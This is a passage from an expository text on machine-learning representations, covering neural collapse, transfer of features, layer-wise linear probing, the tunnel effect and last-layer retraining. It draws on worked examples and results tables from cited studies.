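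Papyan and colleagues regard collapse as beneficial. Between the first pass with almost no training error and the last pass, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for two of the three networks on ImageNet, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%. All the tests used the classes on which the networks had trained, so they don't show how collapse affects reuse of the features.

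### What a collapsed vector contains

After complete collapse, z takes only K different values, and from z you can determine the input's class and nothing more about it. If the classes are equally common, z contains log₂ K bits of information. For a single task, this is Achille and Soatto's ideal of a sufficient and minimal representation, and extractor B meets it.

A collapsed extractor can still serve some new tasks. As in the stitching experiments, a linear head can assign any scores to the K points, so it can classify inputs by any regrouping of the source classes. In the four-class arrangement above, one linear head can classify shape, another colour, and a third can solve the XOR task. Collapsed ImageNet features would support tasks such as separating animals from objects, but they could not support any distinction within a source class.

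*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an example in which a network learns to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five. If the network maps every image to one of two points, one for each group, its features no longer distinguish the kinds within a group. No head using those features can then exceed 20% accuracy on the ten-way task, however many labelled images it trains on.

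The training labels bring this about, and *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows how with a short decomposition. The probability that a network assigns to "red triangle" is the probability of "triangle" times the probability of "red" given "triangle". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

fine loss = coarse loss + loss within the coarse class.

If a network gives a red triangle a probability of 0.6 for "red triangle" and 0.3 for "blue triangle", the coarse loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits and the within-class loss is −log₂(0.6/0.9) = 0.58 bits. The fine loss is their sum, 0.74 bits (the parts are rounded). Training on coarse labels omits the within-class loss, so separating red triangles from blue ones does not reduce the training loss. The paper adds that fine labels can also improve accuracy on the coarse task, especially with a small training set. An engineer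 who expects to reuse an extractor therefore has a reason to train it on the finest labels available.

### Collapse on training images and on new images

The 20% ceiling applies to inputs that have collapsed, and Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse of z on training images. Hui and colleagues asked whether it also happens on test images. They distinguish a strong form, in which each new image lands on the point of its correct class, from a weak form, in which it lands on one of the K points but perhaps the wrong one. The strong form can't hold in general, because a network trained on only ten images would then be an ideal classifier. The weak form is possible, for instance if one adds layers to a trained network that replace its features with a fixed vector for the class it predicts.

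Neither form occurred in their experiments, which covered five image datasets and three kinds of network. They divided the average squared distance of the features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the centre. This ratio approached zero on training images in many but not all cases, and stayed well above zero on test images in every case. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the ratio fell on test images but rose on training images.

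This can be true even though Galanti and colleagues proved that collapse carries over to new images of the same classes. Their bound on the difference between training and test images shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training images per class, so it describes what happens as the training set grows. Hui and colleagues hold the training set fixed and let training continue indefinitely. The drop in test spread with a larger training set fits both results. An engineer's extractor has a finite training set, so its features for new images still vary within each class.

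Hui and colleagues then tested whether collapse on the training images makes an extractor less useful for other tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of object from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, saved copies during training, and fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight classes from 10,000 other images. Copies with stronger collapse were less accurate after fine-tuning. The same happened with digits when the first task was to tell odd from even. The copies also differed in training time, so something else that changes during training could have contributed. The harm is still notable because fine-tuning let the extractor change, which should have made lost distinctions easier to recover.

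### Class separation and transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives, then reused every network on eight other image datasets. The objectives included ordinary softmax cross-entropy, cosine softmax and label smoothing. Cosine softmax computes each class score from the angle between z and that class's weight vector and ignores their lengths. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1.

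They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance between images of the same class to the average over all pairs of images. A value of 0 means that images of the same class are, on average, as far apart as any others, and 1 means that each class occupies a single direction. The table compares separation with accuracy on the source task and on Cars, where the task is to name a car's model.

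| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, new linear head | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout before the head | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
| Stronger weight penalty on the head | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
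| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on Cars. Across the nine objectives, those that separated the classes more tended to have lower average accuracy with a new linear head (rank correlation −0.93).

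In a second experiment, Kornblith and colleagues changed only the temperature of cosine softmax, the number that divides the scores before the softmax. When they raised it from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Like extractors A and B, these real networks perform almost equally well on the source task and very differently on another.

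Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference on Cars. The fine-tuned networks averaged between 85.1% and 86.4% over the eight collections. The main exception was the scene collection SUN397, where cosine softmax remained 6.5 points behind ordinary softmax (56.9% against 63.4%). Kornblith and colleagues explain the recovery by comparing the networks layer by layer. The objectives produced different representations only in roughly the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes the late layers most. The damage therefore affects people who freeze the extractor at the penultimate layer much more than those who retrain it.

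Higher separation helped when the new task shared classes with the old one. Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, shares 25 of its 37 classes with ImageNet, and label smoothing scored 92.9% on it against 92.0% for softmax. Kornblith and colleagues also fitted new ImageNet heads on 40,000 images held out from the networks' training, and the softmax features, which had the least separation, did worst. They describe the more separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

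Koromilas and colleagues, however, found better transfer with a loss that pushes features towards neural collapse. The loss, NONL, also scales features and head weights to length 1. With a frozen extractor and a new linear head, it averaged 70.7 on eight datasets, against 67.0 for ordinary cross-entropy, and reached 38.1% on Cars, against 25.9%. But another method that promotes collapse, which keeps the head weights fixed in the symmetric arrangement while the extractor trains, averaged only 54.6 and scored 9.8% on Cars.

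On CIFAR-100, both methods reduced the effective number of directions in which the features of one class vary, from 96 under cross-entropy to 18 with the fixed head and 11 with NONL. Less variation within classes accompanied better transfer in one case and much worse transfer in the other, so this measure alone cannot explain how well features transfer. Temperature may also matter. At the lowest temperature Kornblith and colleagues tried, 0.01, cosine softmax scored 62.9% on Cars, slightly above ordinary softmax. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may not separate finer classes within a training class well, but they did not test this.

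### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on 100 classes will also receive images of other things, and a useful system should flag them. One common detector scores each input by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its logits and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. With the head from the first worked example, a typical triangle has logits of 2 and −2 and scores ln(e² + e⁻²) = 2.02. An unfamiliar square whose first feature is 0.2 has logits of 0.4 and −0.4 and scores 0.77. A threshold of 1.5 separates the square from the triangles and circles if they cluster tightly, but if some triangles also have a first feature near 0.2, no threshold accepts those triangles and rejects the square.

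Tight clusters should therefore help detection but harm transfer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested this in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, using the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse were better at detecting images from other datasets (correlation 0.77), but their features were worse for classifying those images (correlation −0.60). Depth may explain part of this, because later layers also differ from earlier ones in other ways.

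Harun and colleagues responded by using different layers for the two purposes. Their network has an encoder, then a two-layer projector, then the head. During training, a penalty keeps each encoder feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which prevents the encoder's features from collapsing. The projector's weights stay frozen in the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, and its outputs all have the same length, both of which promote collapse. The head reads the projector, while a new task uses the encoder. For VGG17 the results were:

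| Features from | Variability within classes | Error on the 100 classes | Error on new tasks | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 12.2% | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| Encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The figures for new tasks and unfamiliar images are averages over eight other image collections. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images.

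The projector's features were far worse than the encoder's for new tasks and far better for detecting unfamiliar images. But even the projector accepted about two thirds of those images, so it is a weak detector. The gain in transfer varied by network. The error on new tasks fell from 49.4% to 47.7% with a ResNet-18 and hardly changed with a small vision transformer (52.7% to 52.6%). In the VGG17, much of the gain depended on also replacing batch normalisation (rescaling features by the statistics of the current batch) with a method that doesn't depend on the batch. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation, the encoder's error on new tasks was 52.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, even with the penalty and the projector.

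In practice, the method splits the network at the penultimate layer for the source task and the detector, and at a layer before the projector for everything else.

### When tight clusters help new tasks

Galanti and colleagues found that tight clusters help a network learn new classes from few examples. They measured the spread of two classes by V, the average variance of their features divided by the squared distance between their means. For a new task with k classes and n labelled images per class, they proved that a head assigning each image to the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). For five classes with five images each, V = 0.001 gives an error of at most 7.7%. The bound is loose and exceeds 100% at V = 0.02, but they obtained much smaller bounds under stronger assumptions about the shape of the clusters.

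The V in this formula describes the new classes, not the source classes. To connect the two, Galanti and colleagues assume that the source and target classes are drawn at random from the same distribution over classes. Under that assumption, a small average V on the source classes implies a small average V on the new ones if there are enough source classes and the features keep every pair of classes apart. This assumption resembles Baxter's environment of tasks, and it excludes cases where the new classes are subdivisions of an old one.

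Their experiments support the emphasis on many source classes. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes and tested them on five-way tasks with unseen classes. With more source classes, the source features tended to be less tightly clustered, but the features of the unseen classes clustered more tightly and accuracy improved. Ranking these networks by their collapse on the source data would therefore have favored those that did worse on unseen classes. In most of the datasets, unseen classes also remained much less tightly clustered than source classes.

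The new classes also do not have to collapse in every direction for a nearest-mean rule to work. For the shape task, extractor A puts the triangles at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the circles at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the variance in each class is 1, and V = 1/4, which makes the bound useless. The nearest-mean rule is still always right, because all of the within-class variance lies in the colour direction and the decision depends only on shape.

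*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) replaces V with the variance along the line between the two class means, divided by the squared distance between them. When the means are known exactly, the error for two classes is at most four times this ratio. If the noise in extractor A's shape feature had a variance of 0.04, the ratio would be 0.04/4 = 0.01 and the error at most 4%, however much the colour varied. Luthra and colleagues proved that no bound based only on the variance can have a factor smaller than four.

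With few labelled images, the other directions matter again, because the head has to estimate the class means. Suppose the labelled examples are one red triangle at (1, 1) and one blue circle at (−1, −1). The nearest-mean boundary is then the line z₁ + z₂ = 0, and blue triangles and red circles lie exactly on it. Luthra and colleagues include terms for this effect, which shrink as the number of labelled images grows.

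They studied self-supervised extractors, which learn from images without labels, so nothing in their training directly pushes them to merge the images of a class. During training, the variance within each class along the line between two class means became much smaller relative to the squared distance between those means, while the total variance within classes stayed large. They also proved that if this ratio is small in one extractor for two independent yes-or-no labels, each true of half the images, the extractor must separate the two labels' classes along nearly perpendicular lines. Shape and colour in extractor A are an example. In synthetic images, the trained extractors encoded factors such as shape, size and colour in roughly perpendicular directions. An extractor can therefore have low variance in the direction that matters for one task and still keep the information that another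 task needs.

### What the head's confidence misses

Many systems use the largest softmax probability as the classifier's confidence and automatically accept predictions with high confidence. This reduces all of z to one number, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out how much z can vary with almost no change in that number. For a vision transformer with 768 features, there are 767 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient of confidence with respect to z. Moving z a very small distance in any of them leaves confidence unchanged to first order.

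The four-class head from the section on mathematics, with rows (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), shows what "to first order" means. A red triangle with features z = (1, 1) gets a confidence of 96.4%. Moving z to (0.9, 0.9) lowers it to 94.8%. Moving z equally far in a perpendicular direction, to (1.1, 0.9), lowers it only to 96.2%, and halving that step would cut the change to about a quarter. Larger perpendicular movements can change confidence considerably, and the direction in which confidence changes fastest differs from one input to the next.

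Reducing the logits to a single confidence score loses information even when every direction in feature space affects the logits. For example, a transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes can have logits that preserve the feature vector z completely, but confidence still reduces those 1,000 logits to one number.

Most of the missed variation may have nothing to do with errors, so Shin and Kim tested which measurements of z help to identify wrong predictions. They scored each one by AUROC, the probability that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one. Used alone, a comparison of z with training images of the predicted class scored 5.6 percentage points higher than a comparison with all training images. When they combined the comparison with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already reflected most of what the distances between classes could show.

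Variation outside the main directions of the features did help. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the training features vary most and, in the remaining directions, measured the distance from z to its hundredth-nearest training image of the predicted class. Adding this distance to confidence matched or improved the ranking in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as unusual photographs and drawings of familiar objects, and small where confidence already worked well. Two versions of the same transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 points, so the 767 missed directions are a poor guide to how many errors confidence misses.

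### Small variation and missing information

A measure of geometry can also mislead in the opposite direction, by indicating collapse when the features still contain the information. The formula of Papyan and colleagues counts variation within classes only in the directions that the class means span, because the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B is zero in all others. For extractor A and the shape task, Σ_W has a variance of 1 for colour and 0 for shape, and Σ_B has 1 for shape and 0 for colour. Their product is zero, so A scores 0, the same as B, although only A has kept the colour. The ratio of Hui and colleagues counts every direction and gives 1 for A and 0 for B.

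Counting every direction doesn't show whether information has been lost either, because information does not depend on scale. If an extractor outputs (shape, 0.01 × colour), the ratio of Hui and colleagues falls to 0.0001, which looks like nearly complete collapse, but a linear head with weights (0, 100) still reads the colour perfectly. Such a head is harder to fit with noisy features, few labels or a penalty on large weights, which is one reason stronger separation can lower transfer accuracy before any information has disappeared. Small variation within classes therefore means that finer labels may be hard to read from z, but only exactly zero variation proves that they are missing. An engineer has to fit a head to the finer labels to find out which case applies.

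Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found structure in trained networks that the usual measures of collapse don't capture. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, Papyan and colleagues' measure of collapse fell from 21.3 to 0.034 at the last hidden layer. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also computed the correlations between pairs of units for each class, which don't depend on the size of the variation, and compared the correlations from one half of the class's images with those from the other half. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the halves grew to 61 times its initial value as the features collapsed, and it also grew on the other three datasets.

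Part of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's result comes from units that stop responding to whole classes. At the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the last layer's units were inactive for a given class, and most of those still responded to some other class. The variability still rose after they excluded units that were inactive for many classes. They tested only one type of network, with one loss and one activation function, and did not test whether the remaining variation is useful for another task.

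## Where the boundary between extractor and head lies

The penultimate layer is a convenient place to cut because the head above it is linear, but it isn't always the best place. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan showed this with a network that uses one layer for the source task and an earlier one for new tasks. The Cut assumption is that one known layer is the right boundary. Researchers test it by fitting a linear probe at every layer and comparing the scores.

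### Probes at every layer

Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, put a probe after each of its 16 blocks of layers, and trained each probe to predict the same 1,000 classes that the network had learned.

| Probe placed after | Features per image | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
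| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The probes' error fell at every block except block 8. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left one feature per channel, so probes at later blocks had more features. The extra features can't explain the whole trend, because the error fell from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, which all have 1,024 channels. They regard the gradual improvement in the earlier layers as a by-product, because the training loss acts directly only on the last layer.

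Depth can help even without training. On handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had an error of 8%, while probes on the layers of an untrained network had errors as low as 2%. Some layers of a trained network may also contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half, and found with probes that this half remained unused after training.

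These results support the usual cut, since probes on the last block had the lowest error. But the probes predicted the same classes the network was trained on, and a new task may need a different cut.

### Layers that mainly compress

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that many layers of a classifier add little even to the source task. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs (plain convolutional networks) and ResNets on small photographs, and looked for the first layer at which a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy (85.5% if the final accuracy were 90%). They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the later ones the tunnel. The table gives the layer at which the tunnel starts under this threshold and under a stricter one of 98%. CINIC-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but more images.

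| Network | Training data | Tunnel starts (95%) | Tunnel starts (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

VGG-19 reached both thresholds on CIFAR-10 at layer 7 of 19, so its boundary is fairly sharp. ResNet-34 has no such clear boundary on the same data, since changing the threshold by three percentage points moves the boundary by nine layers.

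Inside the tunnel, the features of each class contract and the class centres move apart, as in neural collapse. Masarczyk and colleagues also measured the numerical rank of the features, the number of singular values of their covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the fully connected network and the VGG, the rank fell in the tunnel to about 10, the number of classes, but it stayed higher in the ResNet.

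The tunnel also hurts transfer to other tasks. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, the best probe was usually at the last layer before the tunnel. Through the tunnel, probe accuracy fell along with the rank. For such a task, an engineer would do better to treat the tunnel as part of the old head and discard both.

Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. A VGG-19 trained on three classes of CIFAR-10 reached the 95% threshold at layer 6, and one trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 reached it at layer 9. The number of images made little difference for VGG-19, which had the same tunnel on CINIC-10 as on CIFAR-10. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel, which always began at layer 4.

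A network trained with tunnel layers depends on their weights, even though the layers hardly improve the probe scores. These weights changed much less during training than those of earlier layers, but resetting them to their initial values severely lowered the network's accuracy. The task itself doesn't need the tunnel layers, since shorter VGGs trained from scratch did about as well as the full network, provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

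### Training data that shorten the tunnel

These networks were all trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, mostly with few classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested a wider range of conditions with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. They trained most of the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested each network on eight other image datasets.

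Harun and colleagues also changed the definition of the tunnel, because a threshold based on source accuracy can put its start too late. In one 17-layer VGG, probes on the source dataset reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets began to fall at layer 9. The new measure divides the penultimate layer's probe accuracy on a new dataset by the best layer's. If the best layer scores 60% and the penultimate layer 48%, the network retains 80% of its best accuracy.

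Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average and only four retained 95% or more. These are some of the comparisons in which Harun and colleagues varied one feature of the design:

| Change | Accuracy retained before | Accuracy retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add randomly cropped and flipped training images | 64% | 78% |
| Remove pooling from the first two stages of a VGG | 65% | 84% |
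| Deepen a VGG from 11 layers to 17 | 89% | 69% |

Pooling shrinks the feature grid, so a VGG that pools early on a 32-pixel image soon has little spatial detail left. Larger images also helped. Increasing the image size from 32 to 224 pixels moved the start of one VGG's tunnel from layer 9 to layer 13, but the effect on retained accuracy was small across all the networks.

Masarczyk and colleagues changed the number of classes and the number of images together in some comparisons. Harun and colleagues varied them separately. Dividing 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had much less effect. In a statistical model of all the networks, the number of classes mattered most for the accuracy retained, followed by augmentation.

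Widely used networks were trained under the favourable conditions, with 1,000 classes, high resolution and augmentation. Among eight such ImageNet networks, Harun and colleagues found no tunnel in six and a weak one in two, both ResNet-50s. They revised the hypothesis to say that the tunnel begins later as the training data become more diverse, and that with enough diversity there is no tunnel.

The two studies also disagree about whether the tunnel is specific to its task. Both trained a network on half of a dataset's classes and then on the other half, saved the network's parts after each stage, and recombined them. The table gives accuracy on the first half of the classes. The ImageNet figures are for 224-pixel images.

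| Parts | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor 1, tunnel 1 | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Extractor 1, tunnel 2 | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| Extractor 2, tunnel 1, retrained on the first half | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Extractor 2 without a tunnel, retrained on the first half | 74.4% | 52.5% |

On CIFAR-10, either tunnel worked equally well with the first extractor, and a new head recovered more accuracy without a tunnel. On ImageNet, swapping tunnels lowered accuracy by 20 points, and keeping the old tunnel helped recover it. The CIFAR-10 tasks had five classes each and the ImageNet tasks had 50, and the architectures also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The tunnel may be task-independent only in easy tasks, where the later layers have little left to learn.

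### Extra layers to throw away

If the last layers adapt to the training objective, a designer can add layers for that purpose and remove them after training. SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues published in 2020, made this practice well known. It trains the extractor with a small network, called a projection head, on top. Each image goes through the network in two altered versions, for example with different crops and colours. The loss is lower when the projection head's outputs are similar for the two versions and different for other images. After training, the engineer discards the projection head and uses the output of the layer below it.

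In the example of the coloured shapes, suppose one altered version of a triangle is red and the other is blue. Extractor A outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If the loss compared these vectors directly, training would push the extractor to drop the colour. A projection head that passes on only the first number gives 1 for both versions, so they match perfectly and the colour can remain in the layer below. The loss doesn't require the extractor to keep the colour, though, because extractor B with the same projection head would match the two versions just as well.

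Discarding a projection head after training moves the cut from the layer where the loss is applied to an earlier one. The designer chooses in advance where the projection head begins, whereas a tunnel forms unplanned during training and starts at a layer that depends on the data. The designer's choice may still not be the best one. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Bordes and colleagues in which discarding certain layers of self-supervised networks improved their accuracy on later tasks.

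### Middle layers of large pretrained models

Language models usually learn to predict the next piece of text or a missing one, so their final layer is trained for a different task from most of those people reuse the models for. Skean and colleagues compared all the layers of several language models, including ordinary transformers and Mamba, which uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, on 32 tasks in classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer becomes too specialised for the pretraining objective.

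*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* collects similar results for narrower properties. Linear probes for sentiment and for political perspective work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for traits such as truthfulness, refusal and flattery worked best at layer 15.

Compression explains these results less simply than it explained the tunnel. Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the features spread over different directions. They divided the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, where Z has one row per input, by their sum to get shares p, then computed the entropy −Σ p ln p. Stronger compression gives lower entropy. For example, two equal shares give 0.69, while shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Models that predict the next token had a pronounced dip in entropy in their middle layers, where the useful layers often lie. Skean and colleagues think the dip reflects a balance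 between keeping information and discarding noise. Low entropy alone doesn't show that a layer will transfer badly, because transfer depends on which differences between inputs the compression removes.

The results for image models are mixed. Skean and colleagues found that the middle layers were better in models that learn to predict an image piece by piece, but that the final layer was best in other image models, including DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. However, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Perception Encoder* that the best features came from intermediate layers in image models trained with a contrastive loss, the type SimCLR uses.

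### Cutting inside a block

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, point out that these studies treat each transformer block as one unit. A block keeps a running vector for each image patch or piece of text. It normalises the vector, mixes in information from the other positions by attention, and adds the result to the running vector. It then normalises again, applies a feed-forward part (a linear layer that usually widens the vector, a non-linear activation function, and a linear layer that narrows it), and adds that result to the running vector. This gives eight places in each block to fit a probe.

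Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 probes at these places. The vision experiments covered 15 models, from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 18 image datasets, for 270 model-dataset pairs. At each place they averaged the vectors over all patches and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The baseline was the running vector after the last block, where the split is usually made.

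The best place was the output of the activation function in the feed-forward part in 64.8% of the pairs. The second normalisation came next at 9.3%, and the running vector after a block was best in only 5.9%. The largest gains over the baseline were about 10 percentage points. For example, the largest DINOv2 model improved from 72.2% to 82.2% at identifying aircraft models.

The activation output is usually wider than the running vector, so a linear probe on it has more inputs and can fit more. Odonnat and colleagues therefore compared the activation output with the equally wide output of the first linear layer in the same feed-forward part. In all four model families, the first linear layer did slightly worse than the baseline on average, and the activation output did better. For the supervised vision transformer, the averages were 64.3% for the first linear layer, 66.0% for the baseline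 and 68.2% for the activation output. Extra width alone doesn't explain the gain, but extra width combined with a non-linear function might.

In a standard feed-forward part, the activation output is σ(W₁v), where v is the normalised running vector, W₁ the weights of the first linear layer and σ the activation function. A linear probe on this output amounts to a two-layer network on v, with a first layer that pretraining has already fixed. For a single patch, the activation output can't contain more information about the label than v does, so a gain over v comes from easier readout. (Averaging over patches complicates this, because the average of the activations can preserve details that the average of v loses.)

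The best place to cut therefore depends partly on how strong the head is. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), Uselis and Oh replaced linear probes with a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially at the third-to-last layer. Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), but an engineer who has already chosen a type of head can avoid the dispute by using that type as the probe. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) finds the best layer separately for each combination of model, dataset, task, probe and feature readout method, which gives 617 curves.

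### Unfamiliar data favour earlier layers

Odonnat and colleagues found that choosing a better place to split the model helped most on the hardest datasets. They measured a dataset's difficulty by the baseline's average error across all models, and this difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the gain from the best split. Part of the correlation is built in, because a model with a baseline accuracy of 99% can gain at most one point. The 307-million-parameter DINOv2 model had that baseline on CIFAR-10 and gained 0.1 points. On simple line drawings, its baseline was 59.6% and it gained 8.4 points.

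The position of the best layer is stronger evidence, because the ceiling on accuracy doesn't affect it in the same way. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on corrupted copies. The best layer to probe moved towards the input as the corruption grew stronger. Gerace and colleagues had also found that the best cut moved away from the output as the source and target became less alike.

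Odonnat and colleagues probed an 86-million-parameter vision transformer before and after fine-tuning it on four image collections. Before fine-tuning, the middle layers gave the highest accuracy when the new images differed strongly from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer, the pattern Alain and Bengio had seen. The penultimate layer is thus a natural place to split a network for the task it was last trained on, but a less reliable one for other tasks.

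Models pretrained on more data also gained less from a better cut. Cutting at the best place removed 15.7% of the baseline's errors for the supervised vision transformers, which saw the least data, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which saw the most. Odonnat and colleagues don't claim that the amount of data caused the difference, because they compared only four families, which also differ in architecture and training objective.

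The best place was different for language models. Across nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, the second normalisation was best in all but one model, at a depth of 50% to 70%, with gains of up to 4 points. The depth usually mattered more than the place within the block, whereas in vision models the place within the block mattered more.

### Choosing the cut without the test data

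Odonnat and colleagues call their largest gains "oracle" gains because they picked the best place by its accuracy on the test images, which overstates the benefit. A model with 24 blocks has 192 places to probe. If every place had a true accuracy of 80%, each measurement on 2,000 test images would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the errors were also independent, the highest of the 192 measured accuracies would be about 2.4 points too high. The actual bias is smaller, because all the probes classify the same images and probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. It still matters when the average gain from the best place is only 1.7 points, as it was for the 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model.

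Gains are much less likely to be due to luck when the place is fixed in advance. For vision, Odonnat and colleagues proposed the activation output in the last block, which beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 pairs and recovered 41.9% of the oracle gain. Allowing the depth to vary raised the recovery to 78.1%, but choosing the depth again required the test data. For language models, they proposed the second normalisation at 60% depth, which recovered 86.0% of the oracle gain and improved accuracy by 2.4 points on average. The running vector at the same depth gave smaller gains and was worse than the baseline for one model.

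They chose these two places after looking at the same test results, so their reply is incomplete. One rule for 270 pairs can't owe much to chance in any single test set, but it may not suit a model outside the study. It failed for one model in the study, the 86-million-parameter supervised vision transformer. That model's activation output in the last block scored lower than the baseline on all 18 collections, averaging 55.2% accuracy against 61.8%, though its earlier activation outputs often beat the baseline. The rule also slightly lowered the average accuracy of three of the four DINOv3 models, including the largest.

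It is safer to choose the boundary using labelled data that are not used in the final test. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) did this for text classification, using 5% of the training data to select four layers and joining their features into one vector. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 63.5% for the selected layers, 54.3% for the last layer and 56.3% for the last four layers joined in the same way. The last four layers are the fairer comparison because they give the classifier the same number of features as the selected layers. The selection varied by task but almost always included layer 15, so much of the benefit may come from that layer, which an engineer could choose in advance.

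The search needs enough labelled data to distinguish the candidates. With only 100 held-out images, the standard error would be about 4 points, which is larger than most of the gains that Odonnat and colleagues measured. In that case, it would be better to compare three or four places that have worked for the same model on other data than to search all 192.

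## Retraining only the head when training data mislead

Labelled data held back from training can help to choose where to split a classifier and to repair one that has learned a misleading cue. The repair works if the extractor's output contains the right feature as well as the misleading one, because a new head trained on the held-back data can then weight the two differently.

Suppose 95% of the triangles in a training set are red and 95% of the circles are blue. Extractor A outputs (shape, colour), and the trained head computes shape + 3 × colour and predicts "triangle" when the score is positive. A red triangle scores 4, but a blue triangle scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a circle. An engineer then freezes the extractor and fits a new linear head on held-out pictures, with equal numbers of all four combinations of shape and colour. Colour is unrelated to the label in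 these pictures, so the new head puts its weight on shape and classifies the blue triangles correctly.

This procedure, last-layer retraining, also tests the frozen features. If it succeeds, they contained the core feature, the one that predicts the label in general, in a form that a linear head can read. If it fails, the result is as ambiguous as that of any failed linear probe.

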